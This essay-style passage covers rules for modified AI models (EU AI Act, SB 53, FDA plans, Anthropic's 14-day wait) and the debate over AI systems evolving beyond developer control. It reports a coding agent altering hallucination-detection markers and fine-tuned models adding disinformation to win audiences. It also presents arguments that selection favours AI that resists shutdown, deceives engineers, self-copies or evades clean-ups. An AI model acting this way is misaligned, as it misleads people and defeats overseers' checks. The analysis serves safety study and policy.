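The Commission counts everything the original provider builds on one large pretraining run as the same model, before and after release. The provider's updates therefore fall under its existing duties and don't start a new set. It must keep the model's documentation up to date and, for the most powerful models, continuously assess serious risks. The Act presumes that the risk-assessment duty applies to models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

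If another company makes the change, it becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or serious risks. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ operations for the most powerful models and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

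Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training text. If the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens, a company that retrains all its weights would need more than 5 trillion tokens to pass the one-third threshold. The dilemmas described earlier, which nearly eliminated misbehaviour on Anthropic's test, came to about 85 million tokens, roughly a sixty-thousandth of those 5 trillion. A small amount of fine-tuning can therefore change a model's safety without coming near the threshold.

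A new provider mostly has to document only its own modification. But if the original was one of the most powerful models, the new provider takes on the full duties for managing serious risks and must notify the Commission.

These duties don't apply to most modified versions. Merging takes almost no computation, and changing a scaffold involves no training. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 20% of the original compute, and all stay under the one-third threshold despite adding 60% in total. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a change below it was significant. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and says it may change its approach.

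**Versions used only inside a company** can still count as on the market. The Commission includes models used in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A version used only for in-house research seems to fall outside this. But if it shares a pretraining run with a released model, it belongs to that model, and the provider's continuing duties should cover it. The clearest gap is a model from a new pretraining run that the company uses only for its own research.

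#### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for complete AI systems with high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. These rules apply to "substantial modifications". A substantial modification is a change made after release that was not planned for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The compliance site sysart.pages.dev advises companies to check every model update, prompt change and search setting against this definition.

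Under Recital 128 of the Act, a substantially modified system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. Systems that keep learning after release are exempt if the provider planned the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. A hiring system that retrains every month within set limits could qualify. An agent that rewrites its own code seems less likely to qualify, because nobody knows in advance what it will change.

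Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that another company can become the provider by making a substantial modification or by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. The second case includes internal tools, so keeping a CV-sorting agent in-house doesn't exempt a company from the rules. The rules generally don't apply to an internal agent that writes code or runs AI experiments, because those are not high-risk uses under the Act.

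These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems already in service on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although the position of public authorities is unclear. The line between a minor and a substantial change is also unsettled. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on it, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

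#### Frontier models in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning by the same developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide what counts. One company could therefore report every major update, while another reports only new pretraining runs. A series of small changes could also add up to a large one without requiring a report, unless the company compares each version with the last one it reported on.

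Deployment under SB 53 means making a model available to a third party, so internal versions don't need a transparency report. Large developers' frameworks must still cover catastrophic risks from internal use. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

#### Medical devices in the United States

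The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release new versions that follow it without asking the FDA again.

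Suppose a program finds bleeding in brain scans, and its approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new hospitals. Each new version must detect the bleeding in at least 92% of 300 test scans that show it. A version that passes needs no further approval. Changing the program to find tumours as well would be outside the plan and would need a new submission.

A plan like this also has to limit how many versions the manufacturer may test, and it should specify when the manufacturer needs new test scans. A version that truly finds 90% of bleeds has about a one in seven chance of reaching 92% on 300 scans. If the manufacturer trains ten such versions and their errors are independent, there is nearly an 80% chance that at least one passes.

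Software that isn't a medical device doesn't need such a plan. Neither do versions that the manufacturer never markets, although separate rules cover experiments on patients.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

The laws above put few limits on using a new version to develop the next one inside the same company. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a voluntary limit in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The company calls the limit an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

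Amodei also proposed legislation with an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. This requirement would apply to many of the internal versions that current rules don't cover.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence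 by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the commitment hopelessly inadequate. He argues that even if a loss of control were six Claude generations away, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the method, but wants a longer wait.

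Techtrenches.dev points out that people outside Anthropic can't see whether it keeps to the wait, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety research. The records described earlier could help with the first problem. If every research job logged the hash of the model it used, an evaluator inside the company could compare those logs with the date when training ended. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could do this if they had access to the logs. They would still need a clear rule for which jobs count as capabilities research.

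The commitment also doesn't specify which versions it covers. When making estimates for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to major new models, a company could improve its current model in small steps and use each new version for research straight away.

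## Selection that developers do not control

Recalls, signatures and waiting periods depend on a person or company controlling which versions get copied. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in PNAS that people may lose this control. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criterion and control copying, as farmers do with cattle, from an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody sets a criterion and whatever spreads best becomes common. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they argue that an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even when the systems are very simple.

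*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, gives the example of Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Its self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no goal. Some evolved into parasites that skipped the resource-intensive parts of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Those neighbours evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed. Cooperative programs also appeared, but cheats then invaded them.

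### What an ecosystem needs

Tierra had four ingredients, and AI development today has most of them.

| Condition | Present today? | Form it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Yes, but people do nearly all of it | Companies deploy models, and users download open weights |
| Inheritance | Yes | Copied weights, adapters, merges, training text written by older versions |
| Variation | Yes | Fine-tuning, merging, code changes written by language models |
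| Selection by the environment | In part | Customers and users choose among models, but most automated searches use a criterion that people set |

Müller and colleagues name two further gaps: people still supply the computers and electricity that AI systems run on, and company policies limit how freely deployed systems can change. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, an ability that did not evolve but could make an ecosystem possible.

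### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had already made a bolder claim, that ordinary competition between companies and between countries could be enough. His argument has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because organizations that hand more decisions to AI will beat those that hold back.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

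He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

For the first premise, Hendrycks relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more copies than others. None of this requires genes. The Price equation describes the result:

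$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w \, \Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is a trait, $w$ is the number of copies a version leaves, and $\Delta z$ is how far the copies differ from the original. If copying is exact, the last term is zero. The trait then becomes more common if versions with it leave more copies, and rarer if they leave fewer.

Suppose 10% of versions are hard to switch off. If they leave 20% more copies than the others in each round, they make up 41% of the population after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. If they leave 20% fewer, their share falls to about 1% after ten rounds. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so the conclusion that selfish versions will win must come from the second premise instead.

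Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect selection to favour AI systems with undesirable traits. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will do better whenever an undetected offence is advantageous. People may adopt an assistant that only seems useful. A system tied into a company's daily operations is harder to remove, and therefore more likely to stay in use.

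He also points out that people could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, but can't read the reasoning of a modern neural network in the same way. This is fair evidence that competition has reduced transparency, but much weaker evidence that it rewards selfishness, since the newer systems succeeded by being better at their tasks.

### The comparison with domestication

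In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from mating, and many breeds have become meek as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection produces selfishness when it is blind, and that Hendrycks shifts from using "natural selection" for any process that meets Lewontin's conditions to using it only for blind selection.

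A population is called domesticated if people control its reproduction. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. But the outcome then depends on what the breeders want, and most AI companies want products that do as they are told.

Competition does not always erode safety. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard, because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards and accidents are expensive. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. The analogy is also imperfect because customers can push a market towards safety only if they can recognize the danger. Everyone can see that a plane has crashed, but users may enjoy a fault such as flattery, as many apparently did with the GPT-4o update.

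Müller and colleagues object that domestication worked because breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help an animal escape. AI developers instead select for cognitive ability. The researchers expect this to make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

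Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs now far outplay every human and are no harder to control than before. This example proves little, because a chess program can only choose moves. A coding agent can alter the files that people use to check it, as one version in the Darwin Gödel Machine did with the markers used to detect its hallucinations. But the developers noticed, as a competent breeder should.

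Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiments as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry rightly replies that people chose the benchmarks that determined which agents reproduced.

### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's case along with the authors' reply, and Boudry soon responded in *What Does AI Want?* Three of their disagreements are about how AI systems work.

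**Testing.** According to the reply, people will be able to judge increasingly complex systems only by their behaviour, and will miss rare catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports the concern about rare failures. A version that fails once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of passing a test of 10,000 tasks, and if its copies then do ten million tasks a day, they will fail about ten times a day. Boudry responds that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a company can run thousands of copies of a bad version at once, while a badly bred dog is a single animal. For now, however, overseers can also read an agent's code and examine some of a model's internal activity.

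Müller and colleagues add that usefulness trades off against controllability, though they offer no measurements in their reply. An assistant that asks permission before every step is easy to control but tiresome to use, so customers may well prefer one that asks less. Boudry expects customers to prefer obedient systems. Both could be right if customers want an assistant that accepts their goals but doesn't consult them about methods.

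The reply warns that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain the ability to copy themselves with inherited changes. Boudry thinks that language models merely imitate deceptive people in their training text and have no stake in the outcome. But a false statement that persuades an engineer to grant access has the same effect whether or not the model has anything to gain. Boudry also argues that deception lowers a version's chances of being kept, because companies retrain models that show it, but this applies only to deception the companies detect.

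#### Facts and precaution

Despite their disagreement, both sides think that people still control most copying and that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be dangerous.

Developers could test whether selection for ability makes versions harder to control by measuring, over many versions, whether the more capable ones more often ignore an instruction to stop. Nobody could safely run an experiment to measure how much damage an AI ecosystem would do. Boudry expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues expect an efficient self-copying system to eventually take resources that people need.

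They also disagree about how to act before the facts are known. The reply cites the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further and want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

Boudry objects that caution has downsides too. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve a special rule.

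Suppose a safety measure costs \$1 billion, the possible loss is \$1 trillion, and experts think the measure would lower the chance of that loss by somewhere between 0.01 and 5 percentage points. The expected benefit is then between \$100 million and \$50 billion. Someone who plans for the worst case will adopt the measure, while someone who trusts the low estimate will reject it, and more data about today's models may not resolve their disagreement.

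### Between breeder and ecosystem

Darwin described a case between natural selection and deliberate breeding, which he called unconscious selection. Farmers who kept their favourite animals changed the breed over time without meaning to. Much of the choice among AI models looks like this. Customers who switch to a more pleasant assistant influence the next generation of models without trying to, because the company sees which version gained users and builds on it.

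Many parties select among versions of an open-weight model. The original developer may select for compliance, but a platform may then choose the derivative that keeps users engaged, and a criminal may choose the one that is best at hacking. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry sees it as breeding done by many people, as when medieval farmers produced crop varieties. He expects the selectors' different aims to pull AI systems in different directions, making it less likely that one selfish type takes over.

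Differences among selectors should limit the spread of traits that only some of them reward. They offer less protection against traits that help almost everywhere, such as seeming more useful than one is. If platforms, companies and hobbyists all slightly favour that trait, their other differences won't stop it from spreading.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when developers merge models and borrow each other's methods. Boudry and Friederich think this mixes the lines of descent, so that natural selection describes the process less well. Müller and colleagues compare it to the way bacteria pass resistance genes to one another, and expect it to speed up evolution. The bacterial example shows at least that mixed ancestry doesn't prevent harmful traits from spreading.

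### Models tuned to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when an audience supplies the selection criterion. They used two open models, Qwen and Llama, with about eight billion weights each. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

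In training, the model wrote two messages about each item. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated people with different personas, who each compared the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular message. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

Models trained with text feedback won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against the same models before this training. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after the training.

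| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

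The paper's headline percentages make the effect look larger than it is. The "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media, where Llama's disinformation fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. With about a thousand test messages per task, Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is the only increase clearly too large to be chance. The overall upward trend is more convincing than most of the individual figures.

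El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained model. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the improvement with simulated customers carried over to real people.

Strictly speaking, this was a breeder scenario, because El and Zou ran the training and could have stopped it or added an accuracy check. But nobody asked for false claims. They appeared when training selected for the approval of an audience that couldn't check them.

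The simulated customers never received the product, either. A real buyer can return a case that turns out not to be silicone, and US law prohibits deceptive selling. The experiment therefore left out much of what Boudry and Friederich expect to keep markets safe. Such safeguards are probably weaker for campaign statements and social media posts, since a reader misled by a false death toll may never find out.

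### Controls on copying

Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. As The Brighter Side of News reports, their proposals include:

- human approval before an AI system deploys or hosts itself
- records of where adapters and merges came from, and reviews of them
- routine tests that make deception costly
- licences, staged releases and audits

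Complete control would be very hard to achieve. A cloud company can refuse to host an unapproved agent, but it cannot control open weights that people have already downloaded. Regulators would also need the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh ask for.

Müller and colleagues stress the danger that partial control favours whatever evades it. Suppose AI systems are copying themselves on the internet, and one copy in 1,000 belongs to a variant that is harder to find. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the variant, and the survivors multiply back to the old total. The variant makes up 1% of the population after the first clean-up, 9% after the second and half after the third. This selection happens only once systems can copy themselves and pass on their differences. Before then, even an imperfect barrier only reduces the number of copies, which is a good argument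 for putting barriers up early.

Boudry doubts that anyone can foresee every route to uncontrolled copying, and he expects people to need compliant AI systems to track down the noncompliant ones. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Few people have a legitimate use for an agent that spreads by itself, so the ban makes sense even to someone who considers the danger remote. Central control over all copying would be far more restrictive, because it would end the release of open weights as it works today. But the narrower ban would still let a developer release a model that can't copy itself, and somebody else could later add a scaffold that lets it.
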